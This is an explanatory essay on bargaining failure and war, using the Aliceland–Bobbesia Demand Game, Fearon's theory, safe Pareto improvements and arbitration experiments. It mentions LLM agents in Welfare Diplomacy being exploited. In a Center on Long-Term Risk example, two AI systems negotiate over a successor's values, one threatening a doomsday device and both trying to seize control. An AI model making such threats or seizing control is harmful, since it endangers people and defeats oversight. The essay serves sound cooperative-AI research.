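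In Dutta's 2023 paper, two sides whose demands clash can make new demands in the next round, but delay leaves them worse off. In the equilibria Dutta studies, they always reach an efficient agreement eventually. They reach it immediately if they are what Dutta calls "familiar" bargainers, who would not carry out a plan when another equilibrium was better for both. Other bargainers may open with extreme demands and soften them over time. Incompatible demands only cause delay in this setting, but Alice and Bob cannot try again after a clash, because the war ends their game.

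### Different standards of fairness

Two sides can also clash while each is trying to be fair. In an example from Stastny and colleagues, two players each choose between two concerts and get nothing if they choose differently. If both choose Bach, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, they get 2 each. Bach gives the larger total, while Stravinsky gives more to the player who is worse off. Nash's rule, which maximizes the product of the payoffs, recommends a fair coin toss between the two concerts, with expected payoffs of 3 and 1.5. Stastny and colleagues call a clash between such principles normative disagreement.

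The original Demand Game leaves little room for this, because its symmetry makes equal treatment the obvious choice. There is much more room in the version where a lone demand brings Bobbesia 3 instead of 2. Suppose the two countries can agree on a lottery to decide which of them alone may claim the desert. Different impartial standards then recommend quite different lotteries.

| Standard | Aliceland's chance of the desert | Expected payoffs (Aliceland, Bobbesia) |
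|---|---|---|
| Largest total payoff | 0 | 0, 3 |
| Nash's rule, with war as the disagreement point | 1/4 | 0.5, 2.25 |
| Nash's rule, with (0, 0), which each can secure alone, as the disagreement point | 1/2 | 1, 1.5 |
| Equal payoffs | 3/5 | 1.2, 1.2 |

If Aliceland's commission insists on equal payoffs and Bobbesia's insists on the largest total, their demands are incompatible, and each can sincerely accuse the other of unfairness. They could also dispute whether the two countries' payoffs are on a common scale, and the first and last rows make sense only if they are.

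Impartial standards restrict what a side can decently ask for. Stastny and colleagues give the example of a game with equilibrium payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). The second player prefers the second equilibrium, but no impartial standard would recommend it. A sceptic could still say that Bobbesia and Aliceland are choosing between equilibria selfishly and using these standards as excuses, since Bobbesia favours the principle that gives it the desert and Aliceland favours the one that gives Aliceland the most. That is probably true of many human disputes.

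Their experiments also show that the problem can arise without excuses, among agents that simply follow the standard they learned. They used reinforcement learning, in which software agents improve by trial and error, to train pairs of agents in four repeated games, then tested the agents both with their training partners and with agents from other training runs. Two of the games, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a game of collecting coins on a grid, have a single outcome that everyone would recognise as cooperation, and agents that had never met typically cooperated in them. The other two were asymmetric bargaining games, one of them a repeated version of the concert game. In these, agents that had never met did slightly worse than training partners if they followed the same standard, and much worse if they followed different ones.

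Some of the agents had no explicit standard of fairness. In the concert game, training led them to one good outcome in some runs and the other in the rest, so agents from different runs failed to coordinate. Alice and Bob face the same difficulty with their two equilibria. In the other bargaining game, agents also mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating, and punished a partner for taking a coin to make up for an unequal division.

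Stastny and colleagues then made the agents more flexible by giving each one a list of standards it would accept. When an agent detected that its partner was following a different standard, it picked again at random from its own list. It punished only behavior that a different standard could not explain. In the repeated concert game, coordination now failed only when the two lists had no standard in common.

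But when an agent that accepts two standards meets one that accepts only one, the flexible agent ends up following the other agent's standard. Anyone who trains an agent therefore has a reason to limit the standards it accepts, and two agents trained this way may have none in common. Stastny and colleagues regard this tradeoff between avoiding failure and avoiding exploitation as fundamental. It resembles the trouble with promising to back down. They also gave their agents full knowledge of each other's rewards, which real bargainers seldom have.

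### Private information and bluffing

Fearon starts from the observation that war is wasteful. For example, if two states dispute $100 and can fight at a cost of $20 each, with an even chance of winning the whole sum, fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each. Both would therefore prefer any division that gives each more than $30. A theory of war between rational states has to explain why they fail to agree on such a division.

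Overconfidence is a popular explanation of incompatible demands. If each side is sure of winning, each values war at $80, and $100 cannot satisfy both. Fearon argues that this explanation is incomplete. Fully rational leaders with the same information should form the same estimate of their chances, so a disagreement must come from information that only one of them has. In that case, they could avoid an expensive war by telling each other what they know.

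Each side wants a good deal and can get one by misleading the other. Suppose that states A and B are dividing $100, and A makes a final demand that B can accept or answer with war. Each has an even chance of winning the war and taking the full $100. War costs A $20, so A expects to get $30 from fighting. War costs B either $10 or $40, and only B knows which. If it costs $10, B will fight unless it gets at least $40. If it costs $40, B will settle for $10. B therefore always accepts a demand for $60, but accepts a demand for $90 only when war is expensive for it. If there is a 60 percent chance of that, demanding $90 gets A an average of 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = $66, which is more than the certain $60. So A demands $90 and accepts a 40 percent risk of war.

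B could try to prevent this by saying that war would cost it little. But B would say the same if war were expensive, because A would lower its demand from $90 to $60 if it believed the claim. A therefore learns nothing from the claim. To convince A, B has to do something it would not do if it were bluffing, such as mobilising troops. Mobilising may inform A, but it can also make war more likely by making it harder for B to back down.

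Fearon finds this pattern in the crisis of July 1914. On 21 July, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate threats or military action against Serbia. The warning was true but had little effect in Berlin, where the secretary of state, Gottlieb von Jagow, had written three days earlier that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg". The German chancellor hid the extent of his support for Austria's plans so that Germany would not look like the aggressor, and for the same reason he avoided asking directly what Britain would do. Fearon suggests that Britain may not have seen the need for a stronger warning until 29 July, when retreat had become harder.

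Estimates of strength can diverge in the same way. Before the Russo-Japanese War began in 1904, Russian leaders thought they could almost certainly defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his country's chances at fifty-fifty. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces in the region, and it knew more than Russia did about the largely untested Japanese army.

Later work has narrowed the argument. In *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining*, Fey and Ramsay (2010) ask which results hold for every possible negotiation procedure in which either side can reject an agreement and fight. They find that uncertainty about the costs of war need not lead to war. In the example above, a mediator who proposed an equal division would always succeed, because $50 is more than either side can expect from fighting, whatever B's costs are. War was possible only because A could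 make a final demand and chose to gamble.

Uncertainty about military strength is harder to deal with. Suppose that each army is strong or weak with equal probability, that only its own government knows which, and that a strong army beats a weak one 90 percent of the time. War costs each side $10. A strong side expects 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 90 − 10 = $60 from fighting an unknown opponent, so two strong sides together want $120 out of $100. Basing the division on declared strength doesn't work either. A strong side that knows its opponent is weak will accept no less than $80, which leaves the weak side at most $20, so the weak side will claim to be strong. Fey and Ramsay prove that when the costs of war are low enough, uncertainty of this kind creates some risk of war under every such procedure.

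Even where these conditions hold, we cannot use them to predict which disputes will end in war. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular war broke out is like explaining why a coin came up heads. Likewise, in the example above, a rational A faces a 40 percent risk of war, and whether war follows depends on a fact about B that A cannot observe.

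Alice and Bob have no such secrets, so greater openness, the natural remedy for Fearon's problem, would not by itself help them.

### How often bargainers fail to agree

People in laboratory experiments fight more often than these theories suggest, even when everyone knows the payoffs. In one experiment, 144 students at the University of Virginia bargained over $10 in pairs that changed every round. One student demanded a share. The other could accept or make a counteroffer, but a counteroffer reduced the amount to be divided to $9. If the first student rejected the counteroffer, they fought. A fight cost each of them $2, and a random draw gave one of them the whole $9. Both knew the first student's chance of winning, which was 20, 40, 60 or 80 percent.

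Rational players who cared only about money would never fight in this game, since both can work out what a fight is worth and settle accordingly. The students fought in about a quarter of their encounters, and the rate fell from close to 30 percent in the first five rounds to 22 percent in the last five. It did not depend much on how uneven the odds were. Students with better odds demanded more, and their opponents became more cautious.

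Simple error may account for much of this. In one statistical model, players usually choose the better option but make more mistakes when the options are close in value. The model, fitted to the students' choices, gives fighting rates of 21 percent for the early rounds and 18 percent for the later ones, somewhat below the actual rates. Some students may also have enjoyed the gamble, or the chance to punish an opponent who had turned down their offer.

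A simpler experiment at the same university left out the counteroffer, so the second student could only accept the demand or fight. In the opening round, six students made demands with only a 20 percent chance of winning a fight. Theory predicts a demand of $3, but five of the six asked for more, and their opponents fought all five. With practice, and after a period in the opposite role, students made demands close to the predicted ones. Yet fights remained common because students often rejected demands they would have done better to accept.

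These rates do not carry over directly to the Demand Game. The students saw a demand before deciding whether to fight over it, so their fights were deliberate refusals. Alice and Bob make their demands simultaneously, without seeing each other's, and conflict follows if the demands are incompatible. The cost of a fight was also fixed at $2, so the results do not show how demands would change if fighting cost less.

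*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023), an early experiment with language models, adapted the board game Diplomacy, in which seven European powers negotiate and fight over territory. Under the usual rules, only one player can win. In the adapted version, each player earns points every year equal to the supply centres it controls minus its military units. All the players can therefore do well by disarming, but a disarmed player may lose its centres to a neighbour.

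Mukobi and colleagues had models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, which are far behind current ones, play ten-year games with rounds of private messages. Most of these agents disarmed together, scored well, and seized fewer centres from each other than in ordinary Diplomacy. But they were easy to exploit when one or two players used a strategy designed to do so. Disarming left them open to the kind of invasion that Alice and Bob arm to prevent. The main scores measure points and vulnerability to exploitation, not how often the agents made incompatible demands.

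The Center on Long-Term Risk has proposed tests that come closer to the 60 percent example. It wants to find out when current models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives. The tests would begin with conversations and move on to negotiations between language-model agents that delegate to subagents.

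## Changing the split and removing the conflict

A mediator who could change the payoffs of the reduced Demand Game could help in two ways. She could change the split, meaning who gets what when the countries stay at peace. Or she could remove the conflict by keeping the peaceful outcomes the same and replacing war with something that both countries prefer to it. The table shows two ways of changing the split and one way of removing the conflict, with Aliceland's payoff first.

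| Who demands the desert | Original payoffs | Mutual restraint favours Aliceland | Lone claimant pays 0.5 | War replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 1.5, 0.5 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0.5, 1.5 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The last column comes from a variant by Oesterheld and Conitzer in which the principals agree what each combination of symbolic moves will mean, and their representatives then choose the moves. If only one representative makes a demand, that country still gets the desert, but if both do, the result is now mutual restraint instead of war. The peaceful outcomes have to stay as they are, because any change that helped one country would hurt the other.

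The column lists what the countries receive. Play stays the same only if their commissions still avoid a double demand as if it meant war, so the safe Pareto improvement on the Demand Game gives the commissions that goal.

The replacement does not have to be peaceful. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes a general method called renegotiation. Each side writes a program, meaning instructions that can depend on the other side's instructions. The programs first bargain as they would have anyway. They replace the result only if it is wasteful, and the new result is better for both sides.

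In an example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50 percent share. The other demands 80 percent and will trigger a doomsday device if it gets less. With renegotiation, both systems keep these incompatible demands, but each then tries to seize control without the device, so the conflict is less destructive.

### What each change does to the total

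In the reduced game, the two countries get a total of 2 at peace and −6 in war. Let q now stand for the chance of war, rather than for one side's chance of demanding. The joint expected payoff is then

2 × (1 − q) − 6 × q = 2 − 8q.

The split does not appear in this formula. As long as q stays the same, a new split only moves payoff from one country to the other.

Suppose mutual restraint gives Aliceland three quarters of the oil, for payoffs of 1.5 and 0.5. If both commissions still demand the desert with probability 1/4, as in the original mixed equilibrium, there is a 9/16 chance that neither demands it. Aliceland's expected payoff rises by 0.5 × 9/16, or about 0.28, and Bobbesia's falls by the same amount. Their expected payoffs are now 1.03 and 0.47 instead of 0.75 each, and the total is still 1.5.

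Replacing war with (1, 1) adds 8q to the total expected payoff, or 4q for each country. When q is 1/16, each country's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 1, and the total reaches 2, the highest possible in the game.

The countries could also disagree about how the replacement splits the desert. If a double demand gave Aliceland the whole desert, Aliceland would gain 5q and Bobbesia 3q. But the replacement matters only when there would have been a war, so at the original odds even this lopsided version would give Aliceland 1.06 and Bobbesia 0.94.

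Adding the countries' payoffs makes sense only if they are on a common scale, but we can distinguish changing the split from removing the conflict without one. Each country prefers 1 to −3 on its own scale, so both gain when mutual restraint replaces war, but replacing one peaceful outcome with another always hurts one of them.

Fearon similarly argues that real wars are inefficient after the fact, because both sides would have been better off with the same final settlement and none of the costs. He includes even the wars that historians often call wanted, where the leaders who began them thought the likely gains were worth the costs. In the earlier example of two evenly matched states disputing $100, fighting is worth $30 to each, while a coin toss for the whole sum gives each the same chance of winning and is worth $50 to each.

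Other substitutes follow the same idea. *Individually Incentivized Safe Pareto Improvements in Open-Source Bargaining* (Macé and colleagues, 2024) describes a lottery for a disputed territory in which each side is as likely to win as it would be in the war. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that AI systems could agree to honour the result of a simulated war, and mentions single combat as a historical precedent.

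The state that loses the coin toss gets nothing, but it still has its army and could expect $30 from fighting. Fearon calls this a commitment problem. Both sides prefer a bargain to war, but they cannot reach one because one of them would have a reason to break it. The Demand Game has the same problem, so removing the conflict requires binding instructions.

### When a new split makes war less likely

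Commissions that know about a new split may demand the desert more or less often, and then q changes too.

Suppose both commissions know that mutual restraint gives Aliceland 1.5 and Bobbesia 0.5. If Bobbesia demands with probability b, Aliceland expects 2 − 5b from demanding and 1.5 × (1 − b) from refraining. The two are equal when b is 1/7. If Aliceland demands with probability a, Bobbesia expects 2 − 5a from demanding and 0.5 × (1 − a) from refraining. These are equal when a is 1/3. In the mixed equilibrium, the chance of war is 1/21, slightly below the original 1/16. Aliceland expects 1.29 and Bobbesia 0.33. The change is still mostly redistribution, since the total rises by only 0.12 while Bobbesia loses 0.42.

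A payment from the winner to the loser makes war much rarer even though it changes only the split, so it is a harder test of the distinction. Suppose that when only one country claims the desert, it must pay the other 0.5. If the other country demands with probability p, demanding is worth 1.5 − 4.5p and refraining is worth 1 − 0.5p. These are equal when p is 1/8, at which point the chance of war falls to 1/64 and each country expects 0.94 instead of 0.75.

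A new split can reduce conflict, and two parliaments that were sure they would end up in the mixed equilibrium should both welcome this one. It works by reducing the value of victory, here from 2 to 1.5. With a payment of t, the chance of war in the mixed equilibrium is (1 − t)²/16, which reaches zero only when t is 1. A country then gains nothing by winning, because winning, yielding and mutual restraint are all worth 1.

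A new split can also make war more likely. If the country that yields must pay the winner a tribute of 0.5, the chance of war more than doubles to 9/64, and each country's expected payoff is only 0.44. In a pure equilibrium there is no war, so either payment only transfers value from one country to the other.

Some payments leave play unchanged. Sauerberg and Oesterheld construct an example from the version of Chicken in which one player can also concede. Conceding makes a larger total available, which they use to turn every payoff v into 0.5v + 2.5. Daring while the other player swerves still pays 5. Both swerving pays 4 instead of 3, swerving alone pays 3 instead of 1, and a crash pays −2 instead of −9. This halves all the differences between a player's payoffs, so the players' incentives to dare or to swerve stay the same. Such a scheme is impossible in the Demand Game, because its peaceful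 outcomes already give the two countries the largest possible total.

### Why optimistic sides reject an agreed split

Parliaments that expect to win will be less keen on a new split. Suppose Aliceland thinks that its commission will win the desert alone with probability 0.8, go to war with probability 0.1, and yield to a lone demand from Bobbesia with probability 0.1. It then values default play at

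0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × (−3) + 0.1 × 0 = 1.3,

so it refuses an agreement on mutual restraint, which would give it 1 for certain. The payment of 0.5 does not tempt it either. Even if war became a quarter as likely, as in the mixed equilibrium, and mutual restraint took its place the rest of the time, Aliceland would expect only 1.25.

Bobbesia may believe the same about itself. Each country then wants at least 1.3, and no agreement can give them a total of 2.6. They agree that the chance of war is 0.1, which makes default play worth 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 to the two of them together. But each expects the other to yield, and only one of them can win.

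If the countries were less optimistic, they could reach a deal, because both would give up something to avoid the risk of war. If both put that risk at 0.1 and expect that they would never both show restraint by default, they can agree on 1 each as long as neither thinks its chance of winning alone is above 0.65.

Optimism on only one side does not prevent an agreement. If Bobbesia accepted Aliceland's forecast, it would value default play at 0.1 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = −0.1. Both countries would then prefer an agreement that gave Aliceland 1.5 and Bobbesia 0.5.

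*Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (Slantchev and Tarar, 2011) finds a similar pattern in a model where one state makes a final offer to a rival that may be strong or weak. Suppose a strong rival would win a war 70 percent of the time and a weak one 30 percent, and that war costs each side a tenth of the prize. Both types would accept 60 percent of the prize, but only a weak rival would accept 20 percent. The first state does better with the low offer if it thinks the rival has less than a two-thirds chance of being strong, and war follows if the rival is in fact strong. There is no war if the first state is pessimistic enough to make the high offer, or if the rival knows that it is weak.

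Fey and Ramsay argued in 2007 that mutual optimism cannot lead two rational states into war. Slantchev and Tarar replied that Fey and Ramsay's model lets either side impose peace terms on an opponent that would rather fight. The model's rules therefore prevent war, whatever the two sides believe.

In Slantchev and Tarar's model, better intelligence could uncover the rival's strength. Aliceland and Bobbesia are instead optimistic about which equilibrium their commissions will reach. Macé and colleagues point out that even highly capable agents may start from different assumptions, or reason differently when their computing power is limited. So two parliaments could share everything they know and still both expect to win.

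Removing the conflict avoids the dispute over who would win. If a double demand brings 1 instead of −3, and play stays the same, Aliceland expects

0.8 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.7.

Bobbesia also forecasts 1.7 for itself. The two forecasts cannot both be right, since they add up to 3.4, but each country still expects to gain 0.4 over default play. A country that puts the chance of war at w expects to gain 4w, whatever it thinks about the other outcomes. If Aliceland puts the chance at 0.1 and Bobbesia puts it at 0.3, they expect to gain 0.4 and 1.2 respectively. A country that is certain of victory expects neither to gain nor to lose by agreeing.

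### The argument and its premises

The argument for removing the conflict can be set out as follows:

1. Each side prefers the replacement to war.
2. No peaceful outcome becomes worse for either side.
3. The representatives make the same demands as they would have made in default play.
4. Therefore, neither side ends up worse off than in default play, and both end up better off whenever default play would have led to war.

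None of the premises includes a probability, so the two sides do not have to agree about the default, or even have an opinion about it.

Peaceful outcomes can lose value even if nobody changes them directly. Oesterheld and Conitzer give the example of Chicken, in which a driver wins the admiration of friends by accepting a grave risk. If the friends know that a crash would be harmless, they have less to admire, so daring may be worth less. A government that wants a reputation for resolve could object to a harmless substitute for war for the same reason.

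Protecting every peaceful outcome also rules out some good agreements. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a game in which, once dominated actions are eliminated, either side can get 4 while the other gets 0. A dominated pair of actions would give them 3 each. Suppose the representatives reach each of the two lopsided outcomes half of the time. Default play is then worth 2 to each side on average, and principals who knew this would agree on 3 each. But a safe Pareto improvement must still give 4 to the side that would have won 4, and no outcome of the game does this while giving the other side more than 0. There is no conflict to remove in this example, and all the available gain comes from changing the split.

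The third premise, that demands stay the same, is the most open to doubt. It also distinguishes this approach from other ways of dealing with conflict.

### Policies that change what a side demands

According to the Center on Long-Term Risk, an attempt to reduce conflict can backfire in two ways. It can lead a side to demand more, which may make the demands incompatible and conflict more likely, or to demand less, in which case others can exploit that side.

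A rule of fair division can cause a war or just change the split. Suppose Aliceland adopts the rule that each country should get 1, and tells its commission to insist on that. If the commission would otherwise have yielded to Bobbesia's demand for the whole desert, it now holds out for 1. Unless Bobbesia changes its mind in time, the two countries go to war and get −3 each, instead of 0 for Aliceland and 2 for Bobbesia. If Aliceland's commission would otherwise have won the whole desert, Aliceland now gets 1 instead of 2.

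The countries avoid war if they adopt the same rule, but they first have to agree on one. A well-known rival to Nash's solution, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, gives each side the same fraction of its largest possible gain. In the version of the earlier lottery for the desert where a lone demand brings Bobbesia 3 instead of 2, with war as the disagreement point, Aliceland's largest possible gain is 5 (from −3 to 2) and Bobbesia's is 6 (from −3 to 3). The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each country 7/9 of its largest gain, which requires a lottery that Aliceland wins with probability 4/9. Under Nash's solution, that probability was only 1/4. If Aliceland insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and Bobbesia on Nash's, they demand winning chances of 4/9 and 3/4, which add up to more than 1.

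Refusing to give in to any threat is a simpler policy. Suppose Aliceland orders its commission to always demand the desert. If Bobbesia learns of this in time, it yields and Aliceland gets 2. If Bobbesia doesn't know and keeps demanding with probability 1/4, the chance of war rises from 1/16 to 1/4. Aliceland still expects 0.75, because demanding and refraining are equally good against those odds. Bobbesia's expected payoff falls from 0.75 to −0.75. If both countries adopt the policy without knowing about each other, war is certain.

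If Aliceland always yields instead, there is no war. As long as Bobbesia still demands the desert only a quarter of the time, Aliceland's expected payoff is again 0.75, and Bobbesia's rises to 1.25. But once Bobbesia notices the policy, it will demand the desert every time and leave Aliceland with nothing.

Removing the conflict avoids both dangers if demands stay the same. Aliceland can offer to replace war on the condition that Bobbesia accepts the same arrangement. If Bobbesia refuses, Aliceland's commission plays as it would have without the offer, so war is as likely as before and Aliceland is no easier to exploit.

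The premise is certainly true in one situation. Suppose both commissions have written down their demands and sealed them in envelopes, and neither expected the rules to change. Before anyone opens the envelopes, the parliaments agree that a double demand will lead to mutual restraint instead of war. The agreement cannot change the demands, because the commissions have already made them, and both parliaments can sign it without knowing what the envelopes contain.

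We can be much less confident if people expect the agreement in advance. A commission that expects a double demand to end harmlessly has less reason to yield, and a parliament that expects the same may appoint a bolder commission. If both countries then demanded the desert every time, each would get 1, and a country that had valued default play at 1.3 would regret having signed.

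## Why cheaper conflict can mean more conflict

Suppose Aliceland and Bobbesia sign a treaty that bans the bombing of cities. A war over the desert would now do less damage, and both commissions know it. If they demanded the desert as often as before, both countries would gain. But a commission yields only because it fears a war, and the treaty has reduced that fear.

### The cost of war and the chance of war

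Suppose war gives each country a payoff of −c, where c is 3 in the original game, with the other payoffs unchanged. If Bobbesia demands the desert with probability q, demanding is worth 2 − (2 + c)q to Aliceland and refraining is worth 1 − q. The two are equal when q is 1/(1 + c). The same holds for Bobbesia, so in the mixed equilibrium each country demands with probability 1/(1 + c), the chance of war is 1/(1 + c)², and each country's expected payoff is c/(1 + c). If the payoff from war is above 0, the mixed equilibrium disappears and both countries always demand.

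| War pays each country | Chance that each demands | Chance of war | Each country expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9 | 1/10 | 1/100 | 0.90 |
| −3 | 1/4 | 1/16 | 0.75 |
| −1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.50 |
| −1/3 | 3/4 | 9/16 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

If the treaty cuts the cost of war from 3 to 1 and the commissions don't react, each country's expected payoff rises from 0.75 to 0.875. If the commissions move to the new mixed equilibrium, the expected payoff falls to 0.5. A war then leaves each country 2 worse off than mutual restraint would, down from 4 before the treaty, but war is four times as likely, so the expected loss doubles.

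When the payoff from war is between 0 and 1, demanding is strictly dominant. It is better than refraining if the other side demands, and it gives 2 instead of 1 if the other side refrains. The countries are then in a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which they are certain to fight even though both would prefer mutual restraint. Their payoff returns to the original 0.75 only when war is worth 0.75, which is almost as good as the 1 each gets from sharing the desert.

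By the same formula, both countries do better when war would be more damaging. If each country loses 9 in a war, they fight one time in a hundred and expect 0.9 each. But this depends on the commissions demanding less often. If they still demanded a quarter of the time, each country would expect only 0.375.

### When war becomes cheaper for one country

Suppose instead that Aliceland builds bomb shelters, so that it loses 1 from war while Bobbesia still loses 3. In the mixed equilibrium, each country's probability of demanding depends on the other's payoffs. So Aliceland still demands with probability 1/4, while Bobbesia now demands with probability 1/2. The chance of war doubles to 1/8. Aliceland's expected payoff falls from 0.75 to 0.5, and Bobbesia's stays at 0.75.

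Even better shelters help Aliceland, although moderately good ones make it worse off. If Aliceland gets more than 0 from war, it always demands the desert. Bobbesia would get −3 by fighting, so it yields, and Aliceland gets 2.

### How far to trust the prediction

As in the case where Bobbesia needed the oil more, the mixed equilibrium is a strange description of how two governments would behave. Aliceland has less to fear, but Bobbesia becomes bolder, which is the opposite of what most people would expect.

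In the pure equilibria, making war less harmful changes nothing at first. As long as war is worse than yielding, one country demands and gets 2, and the other yields and gets 0. They avoid war whether they would lose 3 or 1 by fighting.

But commissions that don't know which equilibrium to expect have to guess what the other side will do. Alice should demand the desert if she thinks the chance that Bob will demand it is below 1/(1 + c). The treaty lowers c, which raises this threshold from 25 to 50 percent. Suppose she puts the chance at 40 percent. Before the treaty, demanding has an expected payoff of 0 and refraining 0.6, so she refrains. After the treaty, the expected payoff of demanding rises to 0.8, so she demands. If Bob makes the same estimate about her, both refrain without the treaty, but both demand with it and war is certain.

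For a rough forecast, suppose that each commission's estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100 percent, independently of the other's. Each then demands with probability 1/(1 + c), as in the mixed equilibrium, though neither chooses at random. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) defends mixed strategies in a similar way, citing John Harsanyi's finding that apparent randomness can come from players who each make a definite choice but are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs.

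The shelters have a more natural effect under the forecast from guesses. Aliceland now demands half the time and Bobbesia a quarter of the time. The chance of war is again 1/8, but Aliceland's expected payoff rises to 1 and Bobbesia's falls to 0.25. War becomes twice as likely under both approaches, but a different country suffers in each.

A model without a mixed equilibrium gives a similar result for the frequency of conflict. In *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen 2020), two sides divide a pie worth 1, and each chooses how tough to be. A tougher side gets a larger share but makes a breakdown more likely. In the simplest example, a side's share is its own toughness divided by the two sides' combined toughness, and the chance of breakdown is their combined toughness divided by 12. In equilibrium, each side chooses a toughness of 3, talks break down half the time, and each side's expected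 payoff is 1/4.

Rasmusen assumes that both sides get nothing if talks break down. If each side instead gets b, the same calculation gives a toughness of 3/(1 − b). When b is 1/4, each side chooses a toughness of 4, and talks break down two thirds of the time. Conflict is again more frequent when it does less harm, but here both sides gain, because each now expects 1/3, more than when breakdown left them with nothing. The prediction that conflict becomes more common is therefore more secure than the prediction that both sides end up worse off.

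### Experiments with arbitration

Economists have tested the first prediction by reducing what bargainers lose when they disagree. Under arbitration, an outsider imposes a settlement if the two sides cannot reach one, so they avoid the cost of a strike or a lost deal. Critics have long suspected that arbitration also discourages people from settling on their own.

Bolton and Katok (1998), in *Reinterpreting Arbitration’s Narcotic Effect*, used a game close to the reduced Demand Game. Two students each proposed a division of 100 chips. If the proposals didn't match, each student chose either to accept the other's proposal or to hold firm. If both accepted, a coin toss decided between the proposals. If both held firm, they got nothing in one version of the game. In the other version, a computerised arbitrator gave them equal amounts, 45 chips each on average and never more than 50. Suppose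 both students ask for 60 chips:

| | B holds firm | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds firm** | 0, 0 without arbitration; 45, 45 with it | 60, 40 |
| **A accepts** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

This is a game of Chicken without arbitration. Adding arbitration makes holding firm the dominant choice for anyone who cares only about the average number of chips, just as demanding the desert is dominant when the payoff from war is between 0 and 1.

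Twenty-five fixed pairs played each version for 12 rounds. Without arbitration, 18 percent of the first six rounds and 7 percent of the last six ended in dispute. With arbitration, the rates were 37 and 22 percent.

The students' first proposals were about 20 chips apart both with and without an arbitrator, so having one didn't make their opening proposals greedier. But the students with an arbitrator held firm more often and were slower to moderate their proposals. After each dispute, the gap between a pair's proposals narrowed by about 9 chips without arbitration and about 2 with it. Bolton and Katok conclude that people learn from painful disagreements, and that arbitration slows this learning by making disagreement less painful.

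Students with an arbitrator still lost less on average. A dispute without arbitration destroyed all 100 chips, so in the first six rounds pairs lost an average of 18 chips per round to disputes. An arbitrated dispute destroyed only 10 chips, so even at twice the dispute rate the average loss was below 4. The arbitrator had made disagreement almost harmless, which corresponds to the bottom of the table for the Demand Game, where payoffs are recovering. The experiment does not show what happens when the damage from conflict is only partly reduced, which is where the formula predicts a loss for both sides.

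Other experiments have found similar increases. In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990) let pairs exchange offers until they agreed or ran out of time. There were far fewer disputes when failure to agree left both with nothing than when it led to arbitration. There were also fewer disputes when the arbitrator's awards were harder to predict, which makes arbitration less attractive to anyone who dislikes risk.

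Bolton and Katok's arbitrator was a computer that drew awards at random. Kritikos (2005), in *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, objects that bargainers risk little by asking for more than half if a random arbitrator will give them about half on average. The objection is weaker here because this arbitrator gave each side less than half on average.

Kritikos replaced the computer with graduate students. In each version of the experiment, fifty pairs bargained once over about 13 euros by making alternating offers. In the first version, breaking off talks left both sides with nothing. In the second, the arbitrator could impose any division (conventional arbitration). In the third, the arbitrator had to choose one side's last offer (final-offer arbitration). Going to the arbitrator cost about 4 percent of the money being divided.

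| Share of negotiations that ended in dispute | No arbitration | Conventional arbitration | Final-offer arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashenfelter and colleagues | 11% | 34% | At least as high as conventional |
| Bolton and Katok, rounds 1–6 | 18% | 37% | Not tested |
| Bolton and Katok, rounds 7–12 | 7% | 22% | Not tested |
| Kritikos | 8% | 34% | 14% |

Human arbitrators gave bargainers a reason to make large claims. Under conventional arbitration, most disputes were between one person who had opened with a large claim and another who had opened with a more modest one. The arbitrators usually chose a split between the two claims, and those who had made the larger claims received 58 percent of the pie on average, before costs. This made bargainers reluctant to compromise, which economists call the chilling effect.

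Under the final-offer rule, the arbitrators always chose the less unequal offer, so bargainers gained nothing by being greedy. Disputes were only slightly more common than without arbitration, and with 50 pairs the difference could easily be chance. Making conflict less harmful therefore need not cause many more disputes if the fallback punishes large demands in some other way. But the rule also made equal splits more common. Four fifths of the pairs split the pie equally, compared with fewer than half without arbitration. A bargainer who would otherwise have persuaded the other side to accept a smaller share was worse off under the rule.

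Laboratory studies disagree about the final-offer rule. In *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution* (Dickinson, 2004), 48 pairs bargained over two dollars at a time, for five rounds under each procedure. Every form of arbitration led to more disputes than a rule under which pairs who failed to agree lost the money. In the simplest analysis, the final-offer rule also led to more disputes than conventional arbitration. The arbitrator was a computer, as in the study by Ashenfelter and colleagues, so neither study could show how greed affects a human arbitrator.

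Dickinson suspects that bargainers are too optimistic about what an arbitrator will decide. In related experiments, the arbitrator's awards centred on 500, but the side that wanted a low number expected 466 on average and the side that wanted a high one expected 524. IZA World of Labor's *Alternative dispute resolution*, a review of this research, reports that a non-binding recommendation before arbitration reduces disputes even when the bargainers know it will not influence the award, perhaps because it brings their expectations closer together.

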